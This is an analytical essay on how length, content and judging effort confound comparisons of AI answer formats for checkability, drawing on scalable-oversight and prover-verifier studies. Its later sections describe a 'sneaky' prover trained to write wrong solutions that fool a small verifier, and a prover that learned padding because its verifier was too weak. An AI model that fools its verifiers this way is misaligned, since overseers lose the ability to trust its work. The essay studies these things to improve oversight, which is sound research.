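# Length, detail and information content as confounds when AI output formats are compared for checkability

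## What changes when an answer's format changes

A language model can present the same answer as a paragraph of prose, a list of numbered steps, a set of claims with a quotation under each, a short program, a diagram, or the transcript of an argument between two copies of itself. The output format is the way an answer and its support appear to the person or model checking it. Researchers run experiments to find out which format best helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones, and some report large differences.

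Changing an answer's format usually changes other things too. Numbered claims with quotations are usually longer than a paragraph and contain more evidence, and people spend a different amount of time on them. If judges do better with the numbered claims, the improvement may have nothing to do with the numbering.

### Why the judge is weaker than the system

AI systems now produce some kinds of work faster than people can read it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that one system at the payments company Stripe produces more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes that somebody has to review) a week. Adding agents does not add reviewers, and reading a change properly takes far more effort than clicking "approve". *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes users' current checking of such work as tedious and manual. It proposes that systems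 hand over something that suits the task, such as a short file on how a data pipeline treated missing values, or a web page as a visitor would see it.

Checkability also matters in training. Developers who reward a model for good answers need someone to judge which answers are good, and this gets harder as models become more capable than the people grading them. The problem is usually called scalable oversight. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) studies it in a setting borrowed from cryptography, where a powerful but untrusted "prover" has to convince a weak "verifier" that the output of a hard computation is correct. If the verifier accepts persuasive wrong answers, training will teach the model to write them.

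A weak judge is a person or model that is less able than the system that wrote the answer, or that has less time or information. Examples include a small language model grading a large one and an experienced lawyer with two minutes to check an answer.

### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

Checkability is how well a judge can accept right answers and reject wrong ones from the output shown. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write maths solutions that a smaller model could check. Their paper, *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, takes the terms completeness and soundness for these two abilities from the theory of interactive proofs. Completeness means that an honest solver produces right solutions and the judge accepts them. Soundness means that the judge rejects every wrong solution, including those from a solver that is trying to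 fool it.

Let *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1 if the judge accepts solution *z* to problem *x*, and 0 if the judge rejects it. Completeness requires that, for every *x*, the honest solver's *z* is correct and *v*(*x*, *z*) = 1. Soundness requires *v*(*x*, *z*) = 0 for every wrong *z* that any solver from the same family of models could write. Kirchner and colleagues do not expect people or neural networks to fully meet either condition. They instead aim for a judge that accepts most correct solutions and rarely accepts wrong ones written by a model with a limited amount of training in deception.

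Formal proof systems do much better than that. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) lists protocols for six families of mathematical claims in which the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻²³, about one in eight million. In these systems, both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the verifier asks more questions. *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that this does not carry over to a language model acting as judge because, near the limit of its competence, the model rejects sound arguments and misses flawed ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the accuracy of the verdicts fell to near chance.

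When the judges are people or language models, checkability has to be measured. The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of answers that a judge labels correctly. It consists of accuracy on correct answers, which corresponds to completeness, and accuracy on incorrect answers, which corresponds to soundness.

### What a comparison of formats looks like

To compare answer formats, an experimenter has a model answer the same questions in each one, asks judges whether each answer is right, and reports the judges' accuracy for each format. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with grade-school maths problems in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. They gave each student ten worked solutions in one of four formats. The 125 students whose data they kept correctly judged 73.5% of solutions in plain step-by-step text, 80.6% in text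 they could step through, 82.5% in lines of pseudo-code, and 85.6% in a diagram of linked nodes.

Zhou and colleagues generated all four versions from one tagged copy of each solution, so that the reasoning would stay the same. But the three interactive versions also had a summary of the problem beside the solution, colours that tracked each quantity from the question into the steps, and, in most cases, a display of one step at a time. The plain text had none of these. The 12-point gain from plain text to diagram therefore reflects all these differences together, and the results do not show how much of it came from the diagram.

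### An example: leaving a contract early

An invented case makes the differences easier to count. A dental practice has signed a three-year contract with a cleaning company and wants to leave after fourteen months. Clause 9 lets either side end the contract after the first year on ninety days' written notice. Clause 11 suspends that right while an invoice is overdue, and the practice has one overdue invoice. The model has to say whether the practice may end the contract early. The right answer is that it may, on ninety days' notice, once it has paid the invoice.

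Suppose the model gives this answer in two formats. The prose version is a 120-word paragraph that mentions the notice period and the invoice and quotes nothing. The other version lists five numbered claims in 260 words: the first year is over, either side may give notice, the notice must be in writing, the invoice blocks the right for now, and the contract sets no exit fee. Three of the claims have a quotation from the contract beneath them.

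| | Prose | Numbered claims |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 120 | 260 |
| Reasons | 2 | 5 |
| Quotations from the contract | 0 | 3 |
| Reading time at 240 words a minute | 30 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Conclusion | may leave after paying | the same, unless the format changed it |

Content is the claims, reasons and evidence that an output states. Structure is the order, division, marking and layout of that content. Of the changes listed, the numbers, the line breaks and the placing of each quotation under its claim are structure. The three additional reasons and the quotations themselves are content, and a writer could put them all into a longer paragraph.

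Format can change the answer itself, as in the last row of the table. A model that has to quote the contract clause by clause may find clause 11 when it would have missed it in a quick paragraph, and so give a different answer. A required format can also make the answer worse. *FMBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models follow formatting instructions, warns that format restrictions can affect whether the answer is correct and that pushing hard for structure can distort content.

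*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) measured such a shift by comparing ordinary step-by-step prompting with a prompt that had models restate the question with its key facts marked, then mark the same facts in the answer. With the marking prompt, the models' own accuracy rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on most groups of tasks and by about 11 on a group of trick puzzles. On five datasets with long questions, the output averaged 926 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), against 427 with ordinary prompting, mostly because the model wrote the question out again. Judges comparing the two outputs would therefore see answers that differed in content and greatly in length, as well as in format.

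### Length, content and effort

A confound is something that changes along with the thing under study and could produce the result by itself. In comparisons of output formats, the three main confounds are length, detail and information content. A causal model can treat each as a separate path from the format to the judge's verdict.

- Length: extra words can raise judge accuracy when they make a compressed argument easier to follow, and lower it when they bury the one faulty line or make a thin case look thorough.
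- Content: extra reasons and quotations can raise accuracy by giving the judge something to test, and lower it when they are accurate but beside the point and so lend credit to a wrong conclusion.
- Effort: a format can raise accuracy by getting judges to spend more time, attention or (for a model) computation on the verdict, and lower it by tiring them or by reassuring them too soon.

Letting judges reason before they reply can raise their accuracy as much as showing them an explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) showed three small language models 40 answers to competition maths problems, without explanations, and asked whether each was right. The models were correct 55.0% of the time when they had to reply at once, and 85.0% when they could first write up to 256 tokens of working. When they were given an explanation but still had to reply at once,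 they were correct 84.8% of the time. An experiment that let judges reason in only one condition could therefore mistake a 30-point gain from reasoning for an effect of format.

Changing an answer's length usually changes its detail and information content too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people check the work of AI agents, found that participants missed small but consequential errors in a verbose display that listed every step with summaries in between. The display may have been too long, it may have held too much that was irrelevant to the error, or people may have stopped reading closely. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment on overreliance in which participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort, so a shorter format may get more scrutiny per line than a longer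 one.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compares two formats that differ in length, detail and information content. Crowdworkers judged whether claims about Wikipedia topics were true. One group read a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which included a verdict. Another read ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs averaging 188 words each, or nearly 1,900 words per claim, with no verdict. Readers of the explanation took 1.0 minute per claim and were 74% accurate, while readers of the paragraphs took 2.5 minutes and were 73% accurate. The result is useful for choosing a tool, but it provides very little evidence about explanations as a format, because a benefit from one difference could have cancelled a loss from another.

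### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

A single accuracy figure also depends on how many of the answers were right. In Zhou and colleagues' study, nine of each student's ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything without reading would have scored 90%, above the average for any of the four formats. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they needed to cover nine types of error without exhausting the students. They also asked students to name the faulty step. Students scored 85.2% on this task with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text, a difference that blind rejection could not have produced. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the overall accuracy figures provide almost no information about how often each format led people to reject correct work.

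The opposite imbalance, with more right answers than wrong ones, is more common in real use. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a model gets 90% of questions right, a judge who accepts everything scores 90%. Their measure guards against this by sorting answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a judge could already tell from the answer alone. It then averages judge accuracy over the groups with equal weight, so that blind acceptance scores 50%. A simpler safeguard is to show equal numbers of right and wrong answers, as *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) did. Each participant saw four of each, some with the bare answer and others with an argument for it or with arguments on both sides.

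Even with a balanced set of answers, accuracy on right and wrong answers needs to be reported separately, because a format can simply make judges more trusting. Trusting judges accept more right and wrong answers alike, so they do better on the right ones and worse on the wrong ones, and an average can hide both effects. In the study by Si and colleagues, overall accuracy was nearly the same with GPT-3.5's explanations (74%) and with Wikipedia paragraphs (73%). But when GPT-3.5's verdict was correct, readers of its explanations were right 87% of the time and readers of the Wikipedia paragraphs 79%. When the verdict was wrong, the figures were 35% and 54%.

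The gap doesn't seem to depend on the many differences between a short explanation and ten paragraphs, because Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the highlighting. They took 120 answers with coloured highlights on the facts drawn from the question, half of them right and half wrong, made a second copy without the highlights, and had 63 students judge one version or the other. Students accepted 84.5% of the right answers with highlights and 78.8% without. They also accepted 45.2% of the wrong answers with highlights and 27.8% without. In one wrong answer, the model had counted two field goals in a football report and missed a third, which it had not highlighted, and users took the answer as correct. The dental practice could make the same mistake with an answer that quotes clause 9 word for word and leaves out clause 11.

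Which version is better overall then depends on the model that wrote the answers. If a share *M* of its answers is right, and judges are correct on a share *H*ᵣ of the right answers and *H*ᵥ of the wrong ones, overall judge accuracy is

*P* = *M* · *H*ᵣ + (1 − *M*) · *H*ᵥ

Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to estimate results for datasets on which they had no human judges. With their measured values it gives:

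| Share of answers that are right | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69.7% | 75.5% |
| 75% | 77.1% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% |

The ranking by judges' overall accuracy flips when the model is right about 75% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, highlights improve overall accuracy. In 1,000 answers, judges with highlights would reject about 51 fewer right answers but accept about 17 more wrong ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an accepted wrong answer does, and for a firm that acts on its reading of a contract, it may well be a bad one.

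Effort still slightly confounds these paired figures. Students had two minutes per answer, and if time ran out the researchers recorded the verdict as "incorrect", so a timeout on a wrong answer counted as a successful rejection. Students without highlights took 62 seconds on average and those with highlights took 47, so the group without highlights probably ran out of time more often. Some of the 17-point gap on wrong answers may therefore come from the time limit rather than misplaced trust.

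## When two formats carry the same information

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights that added no claims or quotations to an answer, yet students who saw them accepted more answers, both right and wrong. A layout can therefore change verdicts without adding reasons or evidence. Research on problem solving from the 1970s and 1980s explains how this happens, and information theory implies a limit on how much a new layout could help an ideal reader.

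### Equal information, unequal work

Herbert Simon, in *On the Forms of Mental Representation* (1978), distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two representations are informationally equivalent if a reader could construct each from the other. They are computationally equivalent if the reader can also draw the same inferences from both with about the same amount of computation. A contract and its summary are not informationally equivalent, because nobody can reconstruct the contract from the summary.

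Simon used a rectangle twice as wide as it is high to illustrate how formats with the same information can take different amounts of work to use. One line cuts the rectangle into two squares, and another joins opposite corners. A reader given these facts as sentences, plus the axioms of geometry, has to prove a theorem to tell whether the lines cross inside the rectangle. A reader given the coordinates of the points has to solve a pair of equations, and a reader given a drawing only has to look. For most people, the drawing takes the least work.

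Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, showed that the arrangement of the same facts can change how much searching a problem requires. They used a physics problem with three pulleys and two weights, which asks how heavy the second weight must be to balance the first, and wrote it out as a list of 25 facts. A program with four rules of statics reached the answer (five times as heavy) in seven steps, but had to search 138 elements because the facts were in a list. The facts for a single step were often far apart, and one rule applied only if a weight hung from no other rope, so the program had to search the whole list to rule out another rope. Larkin and Simon then indexed the same facts by position, as a drawing does. This let the program move from each object to whatever touched it, with at most two places to look next.

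The 138 is a count from a simulated reader with a fixed search order, so it indicates where checking takes effort, not how many minutes a person would save. But people who check answers do the same kind of searching. A judge can confirm that the dental practice may give notice after the first year by reading one clause, but has to read the whole contract to confirm that nothing else in it prevents this.

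A diagram can also help by making explicit what the text leaves to inference. Larkin and Simon's second problem is to prove that two triangles are congruent, but the given facts are only about two parallel lines and two lines that cross them. Someone working from the sentences has to construct the triangles and their angles. A drawing of the four lines shows them, although the sentences already imply every fact in the drawing.

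Informational equivalence is therefore a looser requirement than identical content. Suppose one answer gives the notice period and the date on which the practice will pay its invoice, and a second answer also gives the earliest possible exit date. The two are informationally equivalent because any reader can work out the exit date from the first answer, but the second makes an additional claim. A matched-content design, which shows the same claims in both formats, would not allow that addition.

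How much a layout helps also depends on the reader. Larkin and Simon note that someone who reads Russian in Cyrillic and English in Roman letters has great difficulty with Russian in Roman letters, although the words are the same. They conclude that diagrams are useful only to people who know how to use them. Waszek (2023), in *Informational equivalence but computational differences?*, goes further and argues that comparing two representations makes sense only for a particular way of using each. In the pulley problem, Larkin and Simon's program uses the diagram only to find an object's neighbours quickly, which a table could do as well. In the geometry problem, their program finds the angles and triangles through a search that takes a lot of computation, and they then assume that the human eye finds them with almost no effort. Waszek points out that an expert sees more in such a drawing than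 a novice does, so the same drawing gives the expert more to start with.

Waszek's example is a university archive that shelves student files by number. Finding a file by number is quick, but finding one by name means going through the shelves. If the archivists reorder the same files by name, finding one by name becomes quick and finding one by number becomes slow. The layout of the contract answer affects checking in the same way. Placing quotations under the claims they support makes it quick to check whether a claim has support, while placing them in the order of the contract makes it easier to notice that the answer jumps from clause 9 to clause 12. A structure effect (the change in judge accuracy from switching structure while content is held fixed) therefore depends on the structure, the type of judge and the checking task, and it may not carry over when one of them changes.

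### What a new layout can do for an unlimited judge

Suppose a tool redraws a written answer as a diagram and uses nothing but the text. Let *Y* be whether the answer is right, *X* the text and *t*(*X*) the diagram. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the number of bits by which *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for a reader who makes perfect use of it. A theorem called the data processing inequality then holds:

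*I*(*t*(*X*); *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Nothing a tool computes from a text, such as a diagram, can be more informative about the answer than the text itself. A judge with unlimited time and ability could draw the diagram unaided, so receiving it would make no difference. If real judges do better with the diagram, it must be because their time and ability are limited and the diagram saves them work they would have done badly or not at all.

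The theorem applies only if the tool works from the text alone, and this condition is easy to break in practice. A language model asked only to reformat an answer about the cleaning contract may look at the contract or draw on what it learned about contract law in training. It can then add information that the original text lacked. Whether quotations add information also depends on the judge. Quotations from the contract give an unlimited judge no new information if the judge already has the contract, but they may settle the matter if the judge does not.

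Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, built a system that comes close to pure re-rendering. They wanted to avoid what Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it has to learn to be right and easy to check at the same time. One model learns only to solve grade-school maths problems. A second, the translator, learns to rewrite the solutions so that a smaller model can check them, and loses reward whenever it changes the answer. On 1,024 test problems, the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, and its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone. A single model they trained for both goals reached 22.3%.

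This design almost rules out the possibility that a better verdict came from the format changing the answer, but it leaves other explanations open. Kim and Lee observe that the translator's output generally became shorter and more structured during training, so length and structure changed together. They ran no test with human judges. The translator read the problem as well as the solution, but the checking model also read the problem, so the translator could not give it extra information from that source.

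By this argument, a judge with unlimited computation who is given a maths problem could solve it without an explanation in any format. A written solution therefore helps a judge only by saving computation.

The inequality also applies, in the other direction, to Nguyen and colleagues' highlights. The researchers made the plain copy of each answer by deleting the highlights, so the plain copy cannot contain more information, and an unlimited judge would do at least as well on average with highlights. The students did worse with highlights on a balanced set of answers. Apart from any effect of the time limit, that loss came from how they read the answers.

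### Information that a limited judge can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefine information for a reader with limits. They start from a set *V* of prediction rules, which stands for everything that a certain kind of reader is able to do with a text. Each rule *f* takes a text and returns a probability for each possible value of *Y*. The uncertainty that remains after reading is the lowest average surprise that any rule in the set achieves:

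*H*(*Y* | *X*; *V*) = the minimum, over all *f* in *V*, of the average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*)

Usable information is the reduction in that uncertainty compared with having no text (∅):

*I*(*X* → *Y*; *V*) = *H*(*Y* | ∅; *V*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*; *V*)

Suppose half of a set of answers are right. A judge who reads nothing can do no better than give each answer a 50% chance of being right, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose the best available rule for judging the prose version is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence. The remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits, so the prose provides 0.03 usable bits. If the best rule for a diagram computed from the same prose is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence, 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain and the diagram provides 0.28 usable bits. The diagram provides almost ten times as much usable information as the prose, although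 it contains nothing new.

If *V* contains every possible rule, the measure becomes ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality holds again. With a smaller set, computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so for them the encrypted text is as informative as the plain text. For a person or an ordinary language model, the encrypted text is almost useless until it is decrypted. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not contradict the inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes the existing information easier to use.

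The definition implies a rough pattern. Restructuring does not help a judge too weak to use either version, or an unlimited judge, so any benefit must go to judges in between. A study that finds no benefit with one judge therefore has not ruled out a benefit with a stronger or weaker one. In a preliminary run, Kim and Lee tried a smaller checking model and saw limited improvement in how readable the solutions became. This would fit the weak end of the pattern, though they did not measure readability.

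Usable information is hard to apply directly to human judges. It cannot be negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the set *V* always include the option of ignoring the text. Human judges do not reliably take that option, and a persuasive wrong answer can make them less accurate than guessing at random. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the pointwise version of the measure, calculated for one example at a time, can be negative when a trained model would have done better without the input. It also warns against averaging the pointwise values over a subgroup and calling the result usable information, since the model learned from a different mix of examples. Anyone who wanted separate figures for right and wrong answers would run into this problem. *Data Checklist* adds that even for models, researchers cannot be sure of finding the best rule in the set, so they train one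 and measure it on fresh data. Judge accuracy is a cruder measure, but it requires no assumption about what the judge could have done.

### Checking two displays before the experiment

If experimenters can specify what an ideal reader would learn from each display, they can work out in advance how much of a difference between displays could come from information alone. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this for charts. In its example, a participant sees a forecast for the night's lowest temperature and decides whether to salt a parking lot. The participant loses 10 points for salting when it does not freeze and 100 points for failing to salt when it does. The average forecast is always 5 °C, and only the spread around it varies from night to night.

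One display shows the average alone, so an ideal reader learns nothing from it, never salts, and loses 7.96 points per night. Another adds the range of likely temperatures, so an ideal reader salts on the two more uncertain kinds of night and loses 5.69 points. The difference of 2.27 points is the value of the added information. If participants did worse with the average alone, that result would not be evidence about drawing style. Wu and colleagues advise researchers interested in visual design to compare displays with the same ideal score.

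The method also shows whether participants have enough incentive to make an effort. If each point is worth one cent on top of a dollar per decision, an ideal participant earns 92.0 cents without looking at the forecast and 94.3 cents with it. A difference of 2.3 cents gives participants little reason to read any display closely, so the experiment may find no difference between a good display and a bad one.

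Wu and colleagues separate two reasons a reader may score below the ideal. The reader may fail to tell different cases apart, or may tell them apart and then choose badly. Readers who sense which answers are weaker but accept nearly everything are making the second mistake, and a better layout may not help them. Accept-or-reject verdicts cannot separate the two mistakes precisely, because readers with quite different beliefs can give the same verdict. Asking readers for a probability would make the mistakes easier to separate.

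An ideal judge can solve a maths problem itself, so the ideal score for maths answers is 100% in every format. Equal ideal scores on maths answers therefore don't show that two formats have the same content. Comparing ideal scores is more useful for contracts or news reports when the judge has no access to the source.

### Paths from format to verdict

The data processing argument applies when a tool redraws a fixed text. In most experiments, however, a model writes a new answer for each format, so more than the rendering changes. Format can affect the verdict through length, content and effort, and also directly through structure, which affects the search and recognition that Larkin and Simon describe.

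Length is a mediator when the format causes it. If an instruction to write numbered claims makes the contract answer grow from 120 to 260 words, any effect of the added length on judges is part of the format's effect. Length is a confounder when something else affects both length and judges' accuracy. Hard questions tend to get longer answers, and judges do worse on those questions whatever the length of the answer. Stronger models may also write longer answers and make mistakes that are harder to spot.

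Question difficulty can confound the comparison in the same way when a system chooses its own format. Suppose a system answers 100 questions, half of them easy and half hard, and judges are correct on 85% of the easy answers and 55% of the hard ones in either format. If the system uses numbered claims for 40 of the hard questions and 10 of the easy ones, and prose for the rest, judges will be correct on 61% of the numbered answers and 79% of the prose answers. Numbering will appear to lower accuracy by 18 percentage points.

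Experimenters can prevent confounding between format and accuracy by assigning formats at random, or by having the same model answer every question in every format. Comparisons of long answers with short ones remain confounded by difficulty, because harder questions still get longer answers within each format. Adjusting for length by regression therefore needs more assumptions than the randomised comparison of formats.

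### Total effect and controlled direct effect

Let *A*(*f*, *c*) be average judge accuracy when an experimenter sets the format to *f* and the content to *c*. Let *c*(*f*) be the content that the model writes in format *f* if nobody constrains it. The total effect of moving from prose to a structured format is

*TE* = *A*(structured, *c*(structured)) − *A*(prose, *c*(prose))

The controlled direct effect keeps the content at one chosen level, *c*, in both formats:

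*CDE*(*c*) = *A*(structured, *c*) − *A*(prose, *c*)

When the experimenter controls content, this is the structure effect, which can differ for every *c*. Neither formula holds effort fixed, so if a layout gets judges to read for longer, any gain from the extra reading is credited to the layout. An experimenter who wants to exclude that gain has to control judging time as well, and attention is harder to control than time.

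The total effect is the right quantity for a developer deciding whether to ask a model for a different format, provided that the answers and judges resemble those in the experiment. The developer doesn't need to know why judges improve. The controlled direct effect is relevant to formatting existing text, such as deciding whether to add numbering to a detailed paragraph without changing its content. It also matters when applying a result to a setting with a strict word limit, where the additional content would not fit.

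### The contract example with four versions

Suppose an experimenter collects many answers to questions like the dental practice's and has each one written in four versions. Two are thin, with two reasons and no quotations, and two are rich, with five reasons and three quotations. Each pair has one version in prose and one as a structured list. The accuracies below are invented.

| | Prose | Structured | Gain from structure |
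|---|---|---|---|
| Thin content | 62% | 66% | 4 points |
| Rich content | 68% | 74% | 6 points |
| Gain from content | 6 points | 8 points | |

By default, a model writes thin prose or a rich list, as in the original example, so the total effect is 74 − 62 = 12 points. How much of that is due to structure depends on which change comes first, and either order gives a correct calculation. Adding structure first gains 4 points (62 to 66), and the richer content then gains 8. Adding the content first gains 6 points (62 to 68), and structure then gains another 6.

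Structure is worth 6 points with rich content and 4 with thin content, an interaction of 2 points. This is plausible, since putting each quotation under its claim can't help when there are no quotations. The result can also be reported as 4 points for structure alone, 6 for content alone and 2 that appear only when both are present. Splitting the interaction equally gives 5 points for structure and 7 for content, but the equal split is a convention, and any other division would fit the data as well.

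An experimenter who tested only the two versions the model writes unprompted would see 62% and 74% and could not fill in the rest of the table. The 12-point difference would be the same if rich prose scored 74%, and structure added nothing to a rich answer, or if rich prose scored 78%, and structure lowered the score. Zhou and colleagues' 12-point gain from plain text to diagram is also a total effect.

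The table would also look the same if structure only made judges more trusting. If half the answers are right, the 4 points that structure adds to thin content could be the average of a 12-point gain on right answers and a 4-point loss on wrong ones.

Filling in all four cells takes many judgments. If the judgments are independent, an experimenter using the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) needs about 230 per version to detect the 12-point total effect. Detecting the 4-point structure effect with thin content takes about 2,250 per version, and detecting the 2-point interaction takes about 17,000.

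## Formats compared as written, and the time judges spend on them

The simplest way to compare formats is to show judges each answer as the system wrote it, which measures the total effect of the format. The 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues does this, and several later papers build on it. Its judges had only 45 seconds per answer, so the study is also useful for working out how much of a format's effect could come from reading time.

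### A model trained only to be right

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school maths problems and models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. Their starting model had been lightly trained on mathematical text, including human-written derivations. They trained it further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is adjusted to make the rewarded ones more likely. A program checked each final answer, and the reward depended only on whether that answer was right.

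The model became much better at the problems, and its solutions grew longer because it began to solve each question in several ways. Later in training, most of the text made no sense even when the answer was right. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy fell sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

Contractors then judged solutions from the starting model and from the trained model after 3,000 and 7,000 steps. They reliably distinguished correct from incorrect solutions by the starting model. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model could not reliably solve.

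### Training against a small verifier

Kirchner and colleagues instead proposed a game between a large model that writes solutions, the prover, and a small model that scores them, the verifier. In each round, the researchers first train the verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They then train the prover, which is prompted to play either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. The helpful prover is rewarded for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and the sneaky prover for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. The next verifier trains partly on solutions from earlier provers, so its training data includes tricks that worked on earlier verifiers.

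Over the training rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the starting model's and considerably more accurate. It still solved fewer problems than the model trained only to be right, roughly 60% against 80% according to Kim and Lee.

The method worked when the verifier was trained with between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable. In one solution from this setting, the prover begins by repeatedly promising to define useful concepts, then gets the arithmetic wrong. It had apparently learned to write padding because the verifier was too weak to distinguish padding from an argument.

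A verifier can also learn to recognise style instead of correctness. Helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, so a verifier that tells them apart by wording will do well without checking the maths. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small model to guess which prover had written a solution. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The score was close to 1 by the end of the first round and stayed near 0.5 in the last. Under another reward scheme, with a fixed penalty for answers that did not fit the prover's role, the two styles stayed easy to separate throughout.

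The same could happen in any format comparison that trains its judge on the formats being compared. If wrong answers in one format tend to be longer or more hesitant, a trained judge can do well on that format by learning to spot those features, and its accuracy will be a poor measure of how checkable the format is for anyone else. Kirchner and colleagues do not report which surface features gave the sneaky solutions away, so length may or may not have been one.

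### How people judged the solutions

In the main human test, 75 contractors judged solutions from the starting model, the model trained only for correctness, and the helpful prover after each round. They had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every model. The researchers paid them for completed tasks, gave no feedback, and capped each person's work at four hours to limit learning and fatigue. They excluded four contractors who did no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

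To balance the samples, the researchers left out problems on which a model's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. A more accurate model gets more problems right every time, so the problems left for it are probably harder. This may account for some of the judges' trouble with the most accurate model.

The scoring may also have penalised reasonable verdicts. Contractors were instructed to evaluate the whole solution, but the study defines a right solution as one with the right final answer. A contractor who rejected a garbled derivation that ended in the right number would apparently have been marked wrong. This would hardly matter for clear solutions, but it could matter a lot for a model whose text made no sense while its answers stayed right.

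The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. Kirchner and colleagues report that people's accuracy on them fell over the rounds, but this result comes from an earlier pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit. They call the pilot potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice should have improved their accuracy in later rounds, so the fall is either a real effect or fatigue.

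### What a judge can read in 45 seconds

At an illustrative 240 words a minute, a judge reads 180 words in 45 seconds. The sample task that Kirchner and colleagues print has a question of 57 words and a solution of about 230, counting each number and arithmetic sign as a word. Reading both once would take over 70 seconds. In 45 seconds, a judge could read the question and about 123 words of the solution, or roughly half of it. The instructions told contractors that they might not be able to read everything, that this was by design, and that they should guess from what they had read when time ran out.

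A simple model shows how much damage this could do. Suppose each wrong solution has one flaw, equally likely to be anywhere in the text. The judge spots any flaw they reach and accepts the solution if they reach none. With the 57-word question and equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the results are:

| Length of solution | Share read | Accuracy on wrong solutions | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
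| 120 words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 240 words | 51% | 51% | 76% |
| 480 words | 26% | 26% | 63% |

Each line of the 480-word solution is as easy to check as a line of the short one. Real judges skim, and some will solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so the true losses in accuracy are probably smaller. Judges who reject any solution they could not finish checking would instead lose accuracy on the correct solutions.

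A model that solves each problem two or three ways would run into this limit. Neither the paper nor its appendices match or adjust for length, so it is unclear how much of the drop in accuracy came from length alone. Length probably does not explain the whole drop, since more time would not have helped judges much with text that made no sense. But at 3,000 steps, before the text was at its worst, judges may have had readable solutions that were simply too long.

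The logged times do not settle this either. Kirchner and colleagues report the average time contractors took to label solutions correctly. This average leaves out anyone who ran out of time and guessed wrong, so it probably understates how much the long solutions slowed people down.

Kirchner and colleagues still had a reason to limit judges' time. They want to know whether people could check the work of models more capable than themselves, and most adults can check grade-school maths if they have long enough, so the limit makes them weak judges. But it does so by cutting their reading short, whereas the worry about very capable models is that people won't understand the argument however long they look at it. A format that helps a hurried judge may not help one who can't follow the argument, so the 45-second results are mainly evidence about hurried judges.

 

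### What later work took from the study

Later papers mostly treat the study as a training method. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes prover-verifier games as mainly a training device, and contrasts them with systems in which a fixed verifier checks each answer at the time of use. It adds that a human verifier may misjudge even a check that the protocol prescribes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the method as single-agent and aimed at legible reasoning rather than true conclusions. That description is only partly fair, because the helpful prover was rewarded for correct answers as well as convincing ones.

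Kirchner and colleagues had suggested the separate solver and translator that Kim and Lee built. Kim and Lee suggest that another possible cause of the lost accuracy is that the ordinary prover could not reason privately before writing its solution. If so, legibility reduced accuracy partly because the prover had to work out its solution and present it in the same text.

### Four ways to handle judging time

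A fixed limit per item, like the 45 seconds, holds judging time constant. This suits a reviewer who has an hour to get through sixty answers, but it penalises any format that takes longer to read. In the cleaning contract example, a judge with 45 seconds could read all 120 words of the prose answer with 15 seconds to spare, but only 180 of the 260 words in the numbered list.

The time limit could also be set in proportion to length, giving the prose 30 seconds and the list 65. Every judge could then finish reading, but judges of the list would have more than twice as long, and if they did better, the extra time might be the reason. A writer could pad an answer with 100 empty words, and a judge who skipped them would have 25 more seconds for the rest. A fairer rule might add a fixed amount of time for reading the question and looking things up in the contract, since that work doesn't grow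 with the length of the answer.

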